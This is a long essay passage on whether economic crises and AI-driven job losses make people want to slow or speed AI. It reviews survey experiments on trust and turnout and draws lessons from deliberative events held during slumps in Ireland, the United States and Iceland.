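Whether worried people want to slow technology depends partly on which other policies researchers offer them. Gallego and colleagues compared slowing technology with unemployment benefits and social spending. Fan, Ning and He (2024), in *Slowing Down or Adapting to Technological Progress*, gave people in China a wider choice in an experiment about the installation of robots. Respondents preferred training programmes to a tax on robots, a quota on robots or unemployment benefits. They also favoured government intervention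 more in dangerous workplaces than in ordinary ones. Fan and colleagues conclude that people support intervention when they think the workers deserve protection and when the policy balances employment against technological progress.

Retraining was also among the most popular policies in Ladreit's survey. About three-quarters of the people who read about unexplained layoffs supported it. Some worried workers may therefore favor delaying AI because they would favor any policy that would keep them in work. A government that offered credible retraining during a crisis could reduce the pressure to slow AI, although people who saw the training fail might want delay again.

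Overall, the experiments suggest that threats to jobs move opinion more towards protection or delay than towards acceleration. A threat to jobs, presented without any promised benefit, did not make people want governments to speed up AI in any of the experiments. But opinion often did not shift towards protection either, and when it did, the shift was usually small. One reason may be that most people already expect AI to destroy jobs, so they learn little from one more article. Another may be that people who read about somebody else's layoff for two minutes have not lost anything themselves.

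A real crisis would differ on both counts. The closest evidence is a study, summarised by Ladreit, that Karen Jeffrey and Konstantinos Matakos ran during the pandemic. Information about automation and inequality had little effect on most Americans' views on redistribution, but it did seem to change the views of people who had recently been out of work because of Covid. Ladreit found no comparable effect among people who had ever been unemployed. People may therefore respond more strongly to news about automation when their hardship is recent. However, neither result concerns the pace of AI.

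### Slowing AI at work and slowing frontier research

People who want fewer machines in offices and factories do not necessarily want to slow frontier research, which aims to build systems more capable than any that now exist. Gallego and colleagues asked about workplaces, Ladreit about replacing workers with robots, and Menon and Zhang about limiting automation. Heinrich and Witko asked about regulating AI, which could mean anything from labelling chatbots to banning superintelligence. None of these experiments measured support for delaying more capable systems to avert a catastrophe.

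Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he was most concerned about AI causing job losses, including his own. He imagined self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. A rule requiring a human driver in every cab would protect his job while leaving AI companies free to develop a system that nobody could control.

Limits on AI at work overlap only partly with limits on frontier research. A heavy tax on automation would reduce AI companies' sales, leaving them less money for research, and a pause in frontier research would protect jobs that only future systems could do. But a government could tax automation at home while subsidising frontier research to stay ahead of China. Worried workers would then get much of what they wanted, while the chance of a catastrophe might still rise. A pause in frontier research during a displacement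 crisis could also disappoint these workers, because employers could keep replacing staff with the models they already had.

In the October poll, taken in ordinary times, about eight in ten Americans thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to make protecting workers a priority. Respondents could endorse both goals, but a crisis might force a choice between them, for example if a government had the time and money to enforce only one new law. Nobody has asked people under financial pressure which they would choose, and the experiments on job loss give no reason to think they would choose limits on frontier research.

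### Could a slump make people want AI sooner?

An economic crisis could plausibly make people want AI to arrive faster. A country in recession needs growth, households need lower prices, and a government with falling tax revenue might find it harder to turn away an industry that wants to invest. Spanish survey results from 2018 fit this argument. Unemployment was still about 14%, a legacy of the crisis that began in 2008, and two-thirds of the workforce wanted new technology to arrive faster. The survey does not establish that unemployment was the reason, and people may feel differently about AI than about "new technologies" in general.

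The best evidence on prices comes from Magistro, Loewen and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*. In March 2022, they told 8,033 people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States about a manufacturer that was introducing labour-saving technology, and asked them to rate the fairness of the decision from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.23 among people who read only about lost jobs and lower wages, and 3.68 among those who read that some jobs would go, others would appear and prices might fall.

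A third group saw tables of changes in jobs, wages and prices, which the researchers varied at random. Prices had the largest effect. The average rating was 3.19 when the price of the product stayed the same and 3.52 when it halved. Prices were rising quickly in all four countries that spring, which may have made cheaper goods especially welcome. People short of money in a recession might respond the same way.

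Even so, cheaper goods did not change what people wanted governments to do. Support for a tax on automation, guaranteed jobs, retraining and five other policies was about the same in all three groups. People can think a company's decision is fair without wanting the government to encourage other companies to do the same. Halving the price of a car is also a much larger benefit than most consumers could expect from AI during a recession.

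Concern about jobs can lead people to support AI as well as oppose it. In the Quinnipiac poll, Americans opposed the building of an AI data centre in their community by 65% to 24%, but 77% of the supporters gave job creation as a reason. People in a town that had just lost its main employer might find that reason more persuasive. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* reports that in Western Europe, people in occupations more exposed to AI were less supportive of redistribution and left-wing parties, and more supportive of the mainstream right. The proposed explanation is that they expect the wage gains from AI to outweigh the risk to their jobs. If so, they would have a reason to favour AI, because delay would cost them money, and they would feel that loss more in a recession.

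Competition with other countries matters less to Americans. In the October poll, most adults considered growing the economy highly important, but only about half said the same of promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China. A recession would probably make growth more important to people, but it would make them want faster AI development only if they believed that AI would bring growth or that slowing it would prevent a recovery.

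Few Americans seem to believe that AI will make them better off. In YouGov's poll, 64% thought AI was unlikely to produce economic gains for everyone, and only 5% of people in Pew's survey expected it to create more jobs than it destroys. Some of these doubters may still expect to do well themselves. But because expectations are so low, a recession in the United States would probably add more support for delaying AI, at least in workplaces, than for speeding it up. A recession could add more support for speed in a country where most workers expect technology to help them, as most Spanish workers did in 2018.

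## Trust, blame and who takes part

An economic crisis can damage a public debate about AI before it begins, because people may distrust the institutions that organise it, look for someone to blame, or stay at home. Mini-publics are especially vulnerable because their members have to trust the experts who brief them, and because people have little reason to give up several weekends if they expect politicians to ignore their advice.

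### Fear for jobs and faith in democracy

Expecting to lose work to AI may be enough to lower trust, even if the losses never come. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) draws on a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. People who thought AI replaces labour were less satisfied with democracy than those who thought it creates work. They were also less politically engaged with technology, for example in discussing it or helping to shape policy. These differences remained after the researchers accounted for people's politics, social background and attitudes to technology.

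In most of the countries, the prevailing view was that AI destroys more jobs than it creates, but the average answer was only 3.16 on a five-point scale, just past the midpoint (ScienceBlog, *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy*). The survey took place in April and May 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT (Tognetti, 2026, *AI job fears linked to lower trust in democracy*).

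People who are already unhappy with politics may also expect the worst of AI. To test whether expecting AI to replace jobs affects trust, Granulo and colleagues ran experiments with 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States. In both countries, participants who read about a future in which AI replaces human work reported a greater loss of trust in democracy, and were less willing to engage politically with AI, than those who read about a future in which it creates work.

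ScienceBlog describes the effect as "very large" and reports that it appeared regardless of people's politics or earlier views on technology. By convention, a difference of 0.8 standard deviations counts as large. An effect that big from one short description probably reflects an immediate reaction to an imagined future, and it may not last. The experiments compared a bleak future with a hopeful one, so some of the difference may come from the hopeful description raising trust.

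By contrast, in the petition experiment by Battiston and colleagues, a politician's gloomy statement about AI and jobs did not noticeably change people's willingness to sign. The politician also promised to protect workers, which gave readers something to support. Bad news about jobs may therefore put people off politics mainly when nobody offers to do anything about it.

### Whom people blame

Evidence from past crises is stronger because it includes real votes. Algan, Guriev and colleagues (2017), in *The European Trust Crisis and the Rise of Populism*, compared more than 200 European regions before and after the 2008 crash. Unemployment in the European Union rose from 7% in 2007 to 11% in 2013. It soon returned to its earlier level in Germany but climbed above 20% in Greece and Spain. In the regions where unemployment rose most, anti-establishment parties gained more votes, and trust in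 national parliaments and the European Parliament fell further.

Something else might have caused both the unemployment and the distrust, so Algan and colleagues relied on the fact that regions with a large building industry lost more jobs when the property boom ended. They estimated the rise in unemployment they would expect in each region from its earlier dependence on construction, then tested whether this predicted rise was linked to voting. By this method, each extra percentage point of unemployment added 2 to 4 points to the anti-establishment vote. A simpler comparison, which the researchers summarise on VoxEU, gives an increase of about one point in the populist vote.

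The larger estimate is valid only if construction affected voting through unemployment alone. Algan and colleagues found no sign that corruption, education or immigration explained the link. Regions that relied on construction had not voted differently from other regions before the crisis.

Jansen (2023), in *When Trust Becomes A Luxury*, argues that citizens count on democratic institutions to provide economic security, so a visible downturn makes them doubt that those institutions are able, or even willing, to do their job. Consistent with this explanation, unemployment affected trust in parliaments more than trust in courts, and had little effect on trust in the police or in other people. According to VoxEU, Europeans blamed their national and European political establishments. An assembly of ordinary people might therefore keep some of the credibility that a parliament loses in a crisis,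 although the surveys included no questions about assemblies.

People can lose trust without losing work. Trust fell more among older Europeans, although unemployment rose more among the young. Unemployment was also more strongly linked to distrust among people without a degree. Algan and colleagues found that the link between unemployment and voting was strongest in southern Europe and almost absent in a group of countries that included France, Germany and the Netherlands.

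The cause of a crisis seems to matter as well. *The political aftermath of financial crises* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) examined more than 800 elections in 20 democracies since 1870. In the five years after a banking crisis, the far-right vote rose by about a third on average, which would raise a 9% share to 12%. The far left did not gain as much. Anti-government demonstrations almost tripled, and riots doubled. Neither ordinary recessions nor severe slumps without a financial crash had a comparable effect.

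Funke and colleagues suggest that voters may excuse a slump caused by a war or an oil shock but not one they blame on reckless lending and favouritism. Bank bailouts add to the resentment. If so, an investment crisis would be the most politically damaging of the three kinds of AI-era crisis, particularly if governments rescued lenders who had financed data centres. Voters would then have reason to distrust the officials and companies whose advice they would need to judge AI policy. A crisis that began with energy prices might do less harm to trust.

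Blame can also fall on people who had nothing to do with the crisis. Funke and colleagues note that the far right often blames minorities or foreigners. In the survey reported in *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, 37.5% of respondents thought AI would replace workers' skills, reduce employment and wages, and benefit only firms. They favoured taxing and regulating AI but also restricting immigration, possibly because they saw newcomers as extra competition for scarce jobs. A politician could win their votes by promising to restrict immigration while leaving AI alone.

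Even if a public deliberates well after a financial crisis, its government may be less able to act on the result. Funke and colleagues found that governing majorities shrink and parliaments split into more parties. Most of these effects fade within a decade, but a country that waited ten years to decide about AI would probably face very different systems.

### When job losses seem inevitable

Angry people may still vote. Algan and colleagues found no significant effect of unemployment on turnout, perhaps because anti-establishment parties gave people a way to express their anger. But automation seems to reduce turnout. In *Structural Shocks and Political Participation in the US*, Chugunova, Keller and Samila (2023) compared American areas where employers installed many industrial robots between 2000 and 2016 with areas exposed to competition from Chinese imports. Household incomes fell by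 similar amounts in both. Robots reduced turnout in presidential elections by about a million voters over eight years, while imports had no effect on presidential turnout and slightly raised turnout in House elections.

Local politics might affect both turnout and the use of robots. Weak unions, for instance, could change an employer's reasons to automate and leave workers less politically active. Chugunova and colleagues therefore used robot adoption in five European countries to estimate how much of the increase in American robot use came from better technology alone. They still found a drop in turnout.

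To explain the difference, they start from a simple model of why people vote:

> value of voting = benefit if the preferred candidate wins + satisfaction of expressing a view

If people think no government can stop machines from taking jobs, they see less benefit in electing any particular candidate. In early 2021, researchers tested whether people think this by showing 835 Americans a news story about factory layoffs. The story attributed the layoffs to new machines, foreign competition or restructuring, and the researchers then asked who could have prevented them.

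| Reason given for the layoffs | Said they were inevitable | Said the federal government could have prevented them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New machines | 49.5% | 6% |
| Foreign competition | 30.3% | 21% |
| Restructuring | 36.8% | 3% |

Readers considered layoffs caused by automation as damaging as the other two kinds. Only 9% of those who read about automation wanted the government to do nothing. The rest chose financial help for the workers, import tariffs or a tax on labour-saving technology, so even some of those who thought the layoffs inevitable wanted the government to respond. The experiment did not measure whether reading the story made people less likely to vote, so this explanation for the fall in turnout is plausible but unproven.

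Political parties may reinforce the belief that automation is unstoppable. Campaigns showed fewer and cheaper advertisements in areas with many robots, and those they did show were more likely to mention trade. *When Job Losses Feel Inevitable, Voters Stay Home* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a post on a research network's blog, points out that people may hold this belief partly because few parties offer a policy to deal with automation. When the affected voters stay home, parties have even less reason to offer one.

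An earlier wave of automation had some similar effects. Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2024), in *The Political Fallout of Machine Tool Automation in the Mid-20th-Century United States*, found that workers more exposed to automated machine tools had less confidence in American institutions. In the South, voter participation also fell, and third-party candidates gained votes.

These findings give some support to Granulo and colleagues' suggestion that governments and the media could limit the loss of trust by stressing that democratic choices can still shape AI's future. If people withdraw because they think job losses are inevitable, telling them that they aren't should help. The University of Vienna, where two of the researchers work, also quotes Andreas Raff's warning that a public debate focused on job losses can have unintended side effects for democracy.

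But the British and American experiments did not test this suggestion, because they varied what people read about jobs, not whether people thought the future was open. They did not test why trust fell either. Beliefs about automation may also be hard to change. Menon, whose experiment gave people different dates for AI's arrival, called Americans' beliefs about its risks "stubborn", according to UC Merced. And the message that people's choices will shape AI has to be true. If people hear it and then watch a government ignore them during a recession, they could end up more distrustful than before.

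### Who accepts an invitation

People in hardship vote less in ordinary times too. *How Personal Crises Affect Voter Turnout* describes research in which American voters with the most personal crises were almost 20 percentage points less likely to vote than those with none. Hardship may not be the whole cause, since people with unstable lives differ from others in many ways. In the American trial that gave people on low incomes $1,000 a month, the money did not raise their political participation.

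Hardship could be a bigger obstacle to joining a citizens' assembly than to voting, because an assembly takes far more time. People looking for work may not want to commit to four weekends, and shift workers may be unable to. The political scientist Vincent Jacquet interviewed Belgians who had turned down places in mini-publics. Some had clashing schedules or wanted to concentrate on their private lives, while others felt unqualified, disliked public meetings, felt alienated from politics or expected the discussion to change nothing. A recession could strengthen several of these reasons.

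When organisers adjust the draw to match the population, they can choose only among the people who accept, so they can still leave out people in hardship. Suppose they invite 10,000 people for 100 places, and 5% of comfortable people accept but only 2% of people in hardship do. Suppose also that hardship is equally common at every age, in both sexes and in every region.

| | Ordinary times | Economic crisis |
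| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of population in hardship | 20% | 30% |
| Comfortable people who accept | 400 | 350 |
| People in hardship who accept | 40 | 60 |
| Expected members in hardship, out of 100 | 9 | 15 |
| Members in hardship needed to match the population | 20 | 30 |

The assembly matches the country in age, sex and region, but during the crisis it has half as many people in hardship as a representative sample would. Adding a quota for education would not fix this, because an unemployed graduate and a well-paid one count towards the same quota. A quota for income would help, but the people in hardship who accept an invitation may still be more confident or less distrustful than those who decline.

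Having fewer people in hardship in the assembly might not change the vote much. If 60% of people in hardship and 40% of comfortable people wanted to slow AI, 46% of the whole population would favour slowing it in the crisis, compared with 43% of the assembly. The discussion could suffer more, because with fewer members who have recently lost work, a small group might include none of them, and the others would have to guess how delaying AI or rolling it out faster would affect such people.

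An assembly without these members might also agree too easily. In Battiston and colleagues' petition experiment, reading a politician's statement generally moved people towards the balanced petition, which called for both promoting AI and protecting workers. But the statements increased polarisation among people not in work, education or training, and among those in occupations highly exposed to AI. Members with secure jobs could, in good faith, reach a compromise that many people outside the assembly would reject.

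### Distrust as a reason to come

Hardship and distrust do not always keep people out of politics. PsyPost's *Personal crises reduce voter turnout but can spur other political action* reports that Americans going through personal crises were more likely than others to contact officials, attend protests or work on campaigns, although far fewer people did these things than voted. *How Personal Crises Affect Voter Turnout* adds that highly politicised crises such as Covid can raise turnout, because people link their own problems to something politics might fix. Losing a job to AI could also raise turnout if people believed a government could do something about it.

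Some of the strongest supporters of citizens' assemblies are people who dislike ordinary politics. Michael Neblo and colleagues reported in 2010 that the Americans most interested in deliberating were the least likely to take part in traditional party politics, and saw deliberation as a partial alternative to it. In a survey of 15 Western European countries published in 2023, Jean-Benoit Pilet and colleagues found the most support for assemblies among people with less education, little confidence in their own political competence and a dislike of political elites. If a crisis makes more people dislike political elites, it could increase demand for assemblies while damaging trust in parliaments.

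Supporting an assembly in a survey is much easier than giving up several weekends for one, so the people who most want assemblies could still be missing from them. Pilet and colleagues found that support for assemblies depended partly on whether people expected a decision they liked. During a crisis, a worker who expects an assembly to slow AI down might welcome it as a way around politicians, then dismiss it as another tool of the elite if it recommends speeding AI up.

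## Public deliberations held during economic crises

In June 2011, a hundred people met in Dublin to discuss, among other things, whether the Irish government should deal with the economic crisis by raising taxes or by cutting spending. The government had been relying on emergency loans from the European Union and the International Monetary Fund since the previous winter. A year earlier, more than 3,000 Americans spent a Saturday discussing the federal deficit. Neither event was about AI, but researchers surveyed the participants before and after both, so we can see how people's views changed during a slump when they had information and others to discuss it with.

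### An Irish weekend on taxes and cuts

Trust in the Irish government fell from 46% in 2008 to 10% in 2009, according to Participedia's *Ireland Participatory Democracy Pilot 'We the Citizens'*. A group of Irish political scientists responded by setting up We the Citizens, a pilot citizens' assembly funded by the charity Atlantic Philanthropies. They hoped to persuade the government elected in early 2011 to involve ordinary people in political reform. Farrell, O'Malley and Suiter report the results in *Deliberative Democracy in Action Irish-Style*. They were promoting the method they were testing, but they used more comparison groups than earlier studies had.

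The organisers held seven open meetings around the country to find out what people wanted to discuss, then surveyed 1,242 people on the themes that came up. For the assembly, they kept only questions on which many people were undecided or opinion was sharply divided, because those answers seemed most likely to change. We should therefore expect smaller shifts on subjects where most people have made up their minds.

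Many people dropped out during recruitment. *Assessing the impact of deliberation and information on opinion change* (O'Malley, Farrell and Suiter, 2012) reports that 45% of those surveyed were interested at first, but fewer than 30% were once interviewers named a weekend. The organisers invited 160 of them, and 100 came. Members had their expenses covered but were not paid. They broadly resembled the population, though only 6% were aged 18 to 24, half that age group's share of the population. They were more interested in politics than a comparison group (5.2 compared with 4.2 on a seven-point scale), but had similar views on the issues.

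Members spent Saturday on political reform and had only Sunday morning for the economy. They had received a briefing paper in advance that set out both sides. They heard from Nat O'Connor, who ran a left-leaning think tank, and Fergal O'Brien, chief economist of the main employers' organisation. They then talked in groups of about eight, each with a trained facilitator, heard what the other groups had said, and talked again before voting on recommendations.

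In the following weeks, interviewers repeated the original survey with the members and with two other groups. One group of 101 people had received the economic briefing paper but did not attend. The other, of 353 people, had neither read the paper nor attended. Another 500 people answered the survey for the first time, which let the researchers check whether answering it once had changed anyone's later answers.

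Among the members, support for a property tax rose from 40% to 56%, and support for water charges rose from 60% to 85%. Support for selling state assets fell from 48% to 10%.

A water charge would reach most households and a property tax most homeowners, so many members were agreeing to pay more during a severe slump. Members turned against selling state companies, though that might have raised money without new bills. They might have been protecting themselves in another way, if they expected private owners to raise prices or cut jobs. Even so, the slump did not stop them from accepting an unwelcome cost once they had looked at the alternatives.

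The country as a whole was less willing to accept water charges. When the government introduced them a few years later, the charges provoked mass protests, and parliament suspended them in 2016. By then people faced actual charges, and few of them had spent a weekend discussing the subject.

### Was it the briefing or the discussion?

Members of an assembly receive information and discuss it, and either could change their minds. O'Malley and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by comparing members with people who only received the briefing paper. Some of the starting figures in their study differ slightly from those in the first report.

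| Opinion | Assembly members | Briefing paper only | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oppose a property tax | 58% → 40% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Favour water charges | 62% → almost 85% | No change | 49% → 54% |
| Oppose selling state assets | 49% → 91% | 53% → 49% | 50% → 46% |
| Oppose raising taxes | 64% → 49% | 61%, stable | 69%, stable |
| Favour cutting spending | 66% → 74% | 61% → 66% | 63% → 68% |

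Receiving the paper had little effect on average opinion, but attending the assembly often had a large one. Members became more willing to accept both higher taxes and lower spending, which O'Malley and colleagues interpret as a more consistent position, because a country with a large deficit needs one or the other. But support for spending cuts also rose by 5 points in both other groups, so the assembly may have added only about 3 points. The change on taxes is much clearer. Averages also cannot show whether individual members became more consistent, which would require comparing each member's answers on taxes with their answers on spending.

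An average can also stay the same when people change their minds, for example if 20 people who read the paper came to like a tax more and 20 came to like it less by the same amount. O'Malley and colleagues therefore measured how far each person's opinion moved in either direction. Members' opinions moved further than those of people who had only received the paper on seven of the eight economic questions, but the difference was statistically significant on only two, the sale of state assets and the return of student fees.

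The discussion therefore seems to have moved people in the same direction more than it increased the total amount of change. Members' views also drew closer together, though the shift was significant only on water charges and state assets. They may all have recognised a good argument or gone along with the others at their table.

O'Connor and O'Brien took the same side on state assets and student fees, the two questions where the assembly made the clearest difference. Members may reasonably have thought that if a left-leaning think tank and an employers' organisation agreed, they were probably right. Experts disagree much more about catastrophic AI risk, so an assembly on AI might change its members' views less. But organisers could also produce a large shift by choosing witnesses who agreed with each other, and members would not easily be able to tell.

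The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of discussion. Members could question the experts in person, while people at home had only the paper, which some may not have read. People chose whether to attend, and those who came were more interested in politics. *Does talking matter?*, a later journal article on the same assembly, again finds that deliberation had an effect separate from that of information, but this was the effect of the whole weekend, including the experts.

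People who start out knowing less also tend to change their opinions more, according to research that includes *When do deliberative citizens change their opinions?* (Suiter, Farrell and O'Malley, 2016). Most people know less about how advanced AI systems might escape human control than about their own taxes, which is a reason to expect larger shifts on AI. It is hard to say whether this would outweigh the effect of disagreement among the experts.

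### An American Saturday on the deficit

The American event, "Our Budget, Our Economy", took place on 26 June 2010. The recession had officially ended a year earlier, but unemployment was still above 9%. AmericaSpeaks, a non-profit that ran large public discussions, brought people together in 19 communities, and volunteers held smaller meetings in 38 more. *The Difference that Deliberation Makes* (Esterling, Fung and Lee, 2010) evaluated the event using surveys at the start and end of the day and 24 observers.

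The organisers seated people at random at tables of eight to ten, each with a facilitator. Participants read background material that AmericaSpeaks had prepared with 30 budget experts from across the political spectrum. Each table then tried to agree on a package of tax rises and spending cuts, from a workbook of 42 options, that would reduce the projected 2025 deficit by $1.2 trillion, or about half. About two-thirds of the tables reduced it by at least $1 trillion, according to Participedia's *Our Budget, Our Economy (United States)* (2012).

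Overall opinion changed little on the six broad policies in the survey, but many individuals changed their answers. Esterling and colleagues looked separately at liberals, conservatives and people who began the day neutral on the policy. The table gives the percentage of each group who became more favourable to a policy, followed by the percentage who became less favourable. The figures come from the six cities with the most participants.

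| Policy | Liberals | Neutral at the start | Conservatives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raise income tax on the very wealthy | 7 / 12 | 48 / 24 | 24 / 12 |
| Raise taxes on the middle class and the wealthy | 21 / 28 | 33 / 41 | 28 / 13 |
| Create a federal sales tax | 18 / 39 | 23 / 48 | 19 / 19 |
| Cut discretionary programmes by 5% | 32 / 26 | 47 / 32 | 21 / 19 |
| Slow the growth of pension and health spending | 28 / 19 | 49 / 30 | 27 / 18 |
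| Cut defence spending | 19 / 8 | 68 / 13 | 39 / 9 |

Conservatives became more open to taxing the very wealthy and cutting defence spending, and liberals became slightly more open to cutting government programmes. Esterling and colleagues suggest that both sides compromised because they shared the goal of reducing the deficit.

Some of this moderation could be an artefact of the survey. Before the discussion, 57% of the conservatives strongly opposed higher taxes on the very wealthy. This was the most negative answer available, so any change in their answers had to be towards support. People often answer the same question slightly differently the second time, and among these conservatives such random changes would have looked like compromise.

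In *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019) used a statistical model to separate real persuasion from random error. They could test how tablemates' views affected each person's own because participants had been randomly assigned to tables. They did not find the move towards extremes that earlier research had often found in small groups. People who thought their discussion was well informed were the most likely to accept policies that went against their initial leanings. This analysis supports the claim that participants persuaded one another, but it measures the effect of sitting with one set of people instead of another, not the effect of the whole day.

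The Americans were less willing than the Irish to accept costs that would fall on most households. Liberals and neutrals moved against raising middle-class taxes, and strongly against a federal sales tax. Esterling and colleagues think these participants may have worried about fairness, since a sales tax takes a larger share of a poor family's income. They may also not have wanted to pay it themselves. Conservatives, however, became more favourable to middle-class taxes. The Irish assembly is therefore better evidence than the American event that people will accept personal sacrifices in a slump.

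AmericaSpeaks let people register online and worked with local organisations to find people from groups that were missing, so the participants were not a random sample. In the six largest cities, 38% of participants had an advanced degree, compared with 12% of residents. Eighty percent said they were very interested in politics, compared with 40% of people in a telephone survey. They may have found a day of working through budget tables much easier than most voters would.

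The two events also affected people's feelings about politics differently. The Irish members became more willing to get involved and less likely to say that people like them had no influence, mainly because of changes among the women. The Americans felt better qualified to take part in politics by the end of the day, but the share who thought officials in Washington didn't care about people like them rose from 53% to 62%. Spending a day on a hard problem may have made them more critical of the officials responsible for solving it. If an assembly on AI had the same effect, its members could come to trust their own judgment more but doubt that anyone would act on it.

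### Who chose the question, and who paid

Some of the strongest criticism of Our Budget, Our Economy concerned its agenda. AmericaSpeaks had chosen the long-term deficit as the subject in advance, when millions of Americans were out of work. *In Deficit "Town Meetings," People Reject America Speaks Stacked Deck*, a blog post by the progressive advocacy group Campaign for America's Future, reports that 61% of participants in an electronic vote wanted the government to do more to strengthen the recovery, while 25% were opposed. It also reports that 51% supported programmes to increase growth even if they made the deficit larger.

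A government can spend more during a slump and still plan to reduce its deficit 15 years later, so participants could sensibly want both. But they spent most of the day on the deficit. According to Campaign for America's Future, the workbook offered ways to cut Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, but no option of replacing the whole system with a single public insurer. When participants demanded that option, the organisers let them write it in.

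Esterling and colleagues accept that the event could be seen as narrowly framed, since the workbook did not let participants choose to leave the 2025 deficit as it was or let it grow. They reply that participants could add their own options and choose packages that missed the target. They also call it "a sad comment on society" that so few people seemed to believe a balanced forum was possible. Of the participants, 73% agreed that the meeting was fair and unbiased and 19% disagreed. Participants are good judges of whether everyone at their table got to speak, but they may not notice what the briefing left out.

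The funding made critics more suspicious. The investor Peter Peterson had campaigned for years to reduce the federal deficit. His foundation's records list a $2,027,470 grant to AmericaSpeaks in 2010 for a national discussion of the country's fiscal future, and a second entry adds $310,000. MacArthur Foundation's *Grants to AmericaSpeaks* lists $900,000 that year, and the Kellogg Foundation also contributed. Peterson's foundation gave about two and a half times as much as MacArthur, which also paid for the evaluation.

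People given a slanted briefing can still reach conclusions that the sponsor dislikes. The largest funder may have hoped for cuts to social programmes, and a majority of participants did choose to raise the age for a full state pension to 69. But participants also favoured higher taxes on companies and on people earning more than $1 million, a carbon tax, a tax on trading securities, and cuts of 10% to 15% in military spending. Campaign for America's Future called the results a "pretty progressive set of solutions".

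A sponsor has more control over the question. AmericaSpeaks gave President Obama's deficit commission the views of thousands of citizens on how to reduce the deficit, but much less on whether that was the most urgent problem. During a crisis, organisers of an assembly on AI would face a similar choice between asking how AI can help the economy recover and asking how to prevent a catastrophe. Either question would leave out much of the other. AI companies and organisations worried about AI risk would both have reasons to pay for the assembly.

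There was also a dispute over how much people had learned. The Center for Economic and Policy Research, a left-leaning think tank, questioned 74 people as they left the meetings. Its co-founder, Dean Baker, had already criticised the briefing materials. CEPR's *Poll Finds AmericaSpeaks Participants Poorly Informed About the Deficit and Economy* (2010) reports that 84% thought the deficit had been above 2% of national income just before the recession, although it was 1.9% in 2006 and 1.3% in 2007. The 2% cutoff makes this look worse than it was, since an answer of 2.1% would count as wrong. But almost half thought the deficit had been more than 5%, which is a serious mistake.

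Almost half also expected average wages in 2040 to be no higher than in 2010, while official forecasters expected them to be 39% higher after inflation. Only 31% knew that the state pension system could pay full benefits for more than 25 years without any changes. A much larger share, 82%, knew that health care cost far more in the United States than in Canada or western Europe.

A poll of 74 people out of more than 3,000 is weak evidence about the whole event, especially as CEPR gives no details of how it chose them. CEPR also did not question them beforehand, so they may have arrived knowing even less. But it tested what people knew, while the main survey relied on self-assessment, with 85% saying they felt better informed about the challenges and options for cutting the deficit. Some observers also worried that participants were relying more on opinion than on facts.

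The mistakes could have affected people's choices. Someone who believes that large deficits are normal even in good years has a stronger reason to want deep cuts, and someone who expects wages to stagnate has a stronger reason to oppose a gradual rise in payroll tax. These beliefs count as biases because they are factually wrong, and living through a slump may have caused them, since it is easy to assume in a bad economy that things have always been bad and always will be. An assembly on AI that met during a recession might make the same mistake when estimating how much future growth would be lost by slowing AI.

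### What happened to Iceland's constitution

People can deliberate well during a crisis and still have little effect. Iceland's three largest banks collapsed in October 2008, and protests brought down the government a few months later. The country then began to write a new constitution. *'Systematizing' constitutional deliberation* (Farrell, Suiter and Harris, 2018) includes Iceland among a growing number of European democracies that have used deliberation in constitutional reviews.

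In November 2010, about 950 people in Iceland, chosen by lot, met for a day to discuss the values and principles a constitution should contain. Voters then elected 25 people to draft one, though just over a third of the electorate took part. The Supreme Court annulled the election because of faults in how officials had run it, so parliament appointed the winners to a council instead. The council published its drafts online, invited public comments, and delivered a complete text in the summer of 2011.

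In an advisory referendum in October 2012, about two-thirds of Icelandic voters supported using the draft as the basis for a new constitution. Turnout was just under half. Parliament still had to pass the draft both before and after a general election, but it did not hold a final vote before the election of April 2013. The parties that had dominated politics before the crash then returned to power and did not take up the draft.

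The council's members had volunteered to stand and were elected, so Iceland's experience is weak evidence of how a random group of citizens would reason in a slump. It does show how quickly a political opportunity can disappear. The crisis created the demand for a new constitution, but the process took more than two years, and by then voters had chosen a parliament with other priorities. Funke and colleagues found that governing majorities shrink after financial crises, which suggests that this could happen elsewhere. An assembly on AI could also finish its work under a government that had not asked for it.

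In Ireland, the new government had promised a constitutional convention before We the Citizens met. The organisers presented their results to the deputy prime minister in December 2011 and argued for a larger role for citizens. The convention eventually had 66 citizens and 33 politicians, and other assemblies followed. We the Citizens may have encouraged this, but its influence is hard to measure because the government's promise came first.

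### People in difficulty, and other kinds of sacrifice

Neither the Irish nor the American evaluation reports whether participants in financial difficulty reached different conclusions from the rest. Farrell and colleagues compare whether men and women felt they had any political influence, and Esterling and colleagues break down opinions on the budget by ideology and age. AmericaSpeaks asked people about their income when they registered, but the evaluation used this only to check how representative the participants were.

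By that measure, low earners were fairly well represented in some places. In the six largest cities, 46% of participants had household incomes below $50,000, compared with 44% of residents. Across the whole event, however, they were underrepresented, at 38% of participants compared with 48% in the census, according to Participedia. But income is a crude guide to economic distress. A retired couple with a secure $40,000 pension might have felt no effect from the recession, while an engineer who had just lost a job could still have reported last year's salary.

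The 16-point rise in support for a property tax in the Irish assembly could have come from all kinds of members, or mostly from those who could afford to pay. If it came mostly from those who could afford it, the assembly showed that comfortable people are willing to make sacrifices in a slump, which is much less surprising. Average support could also have risen by the same amount even if members in financial difficulty had become more opposed.

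We also do not know whether the crisis affected how well people deliberated, because the researchers had no matching events from before the crash for comparison. The Irish members might have supported water charges in a boom too, or might have needed the emergency to take the question seriously.

Slowing AI would involve a different kind of sacrifice. The Irish members were already living through the crisis, and a property tax was a direct way to deal with it. Someone who accepts a delay in AI to reduce catastrophic risk gives up possible income to prevent a harm that may never occur, and does nothing about the economic crisis. People willing to accept a property tax during a crisis could still be unwilling to slow AI.

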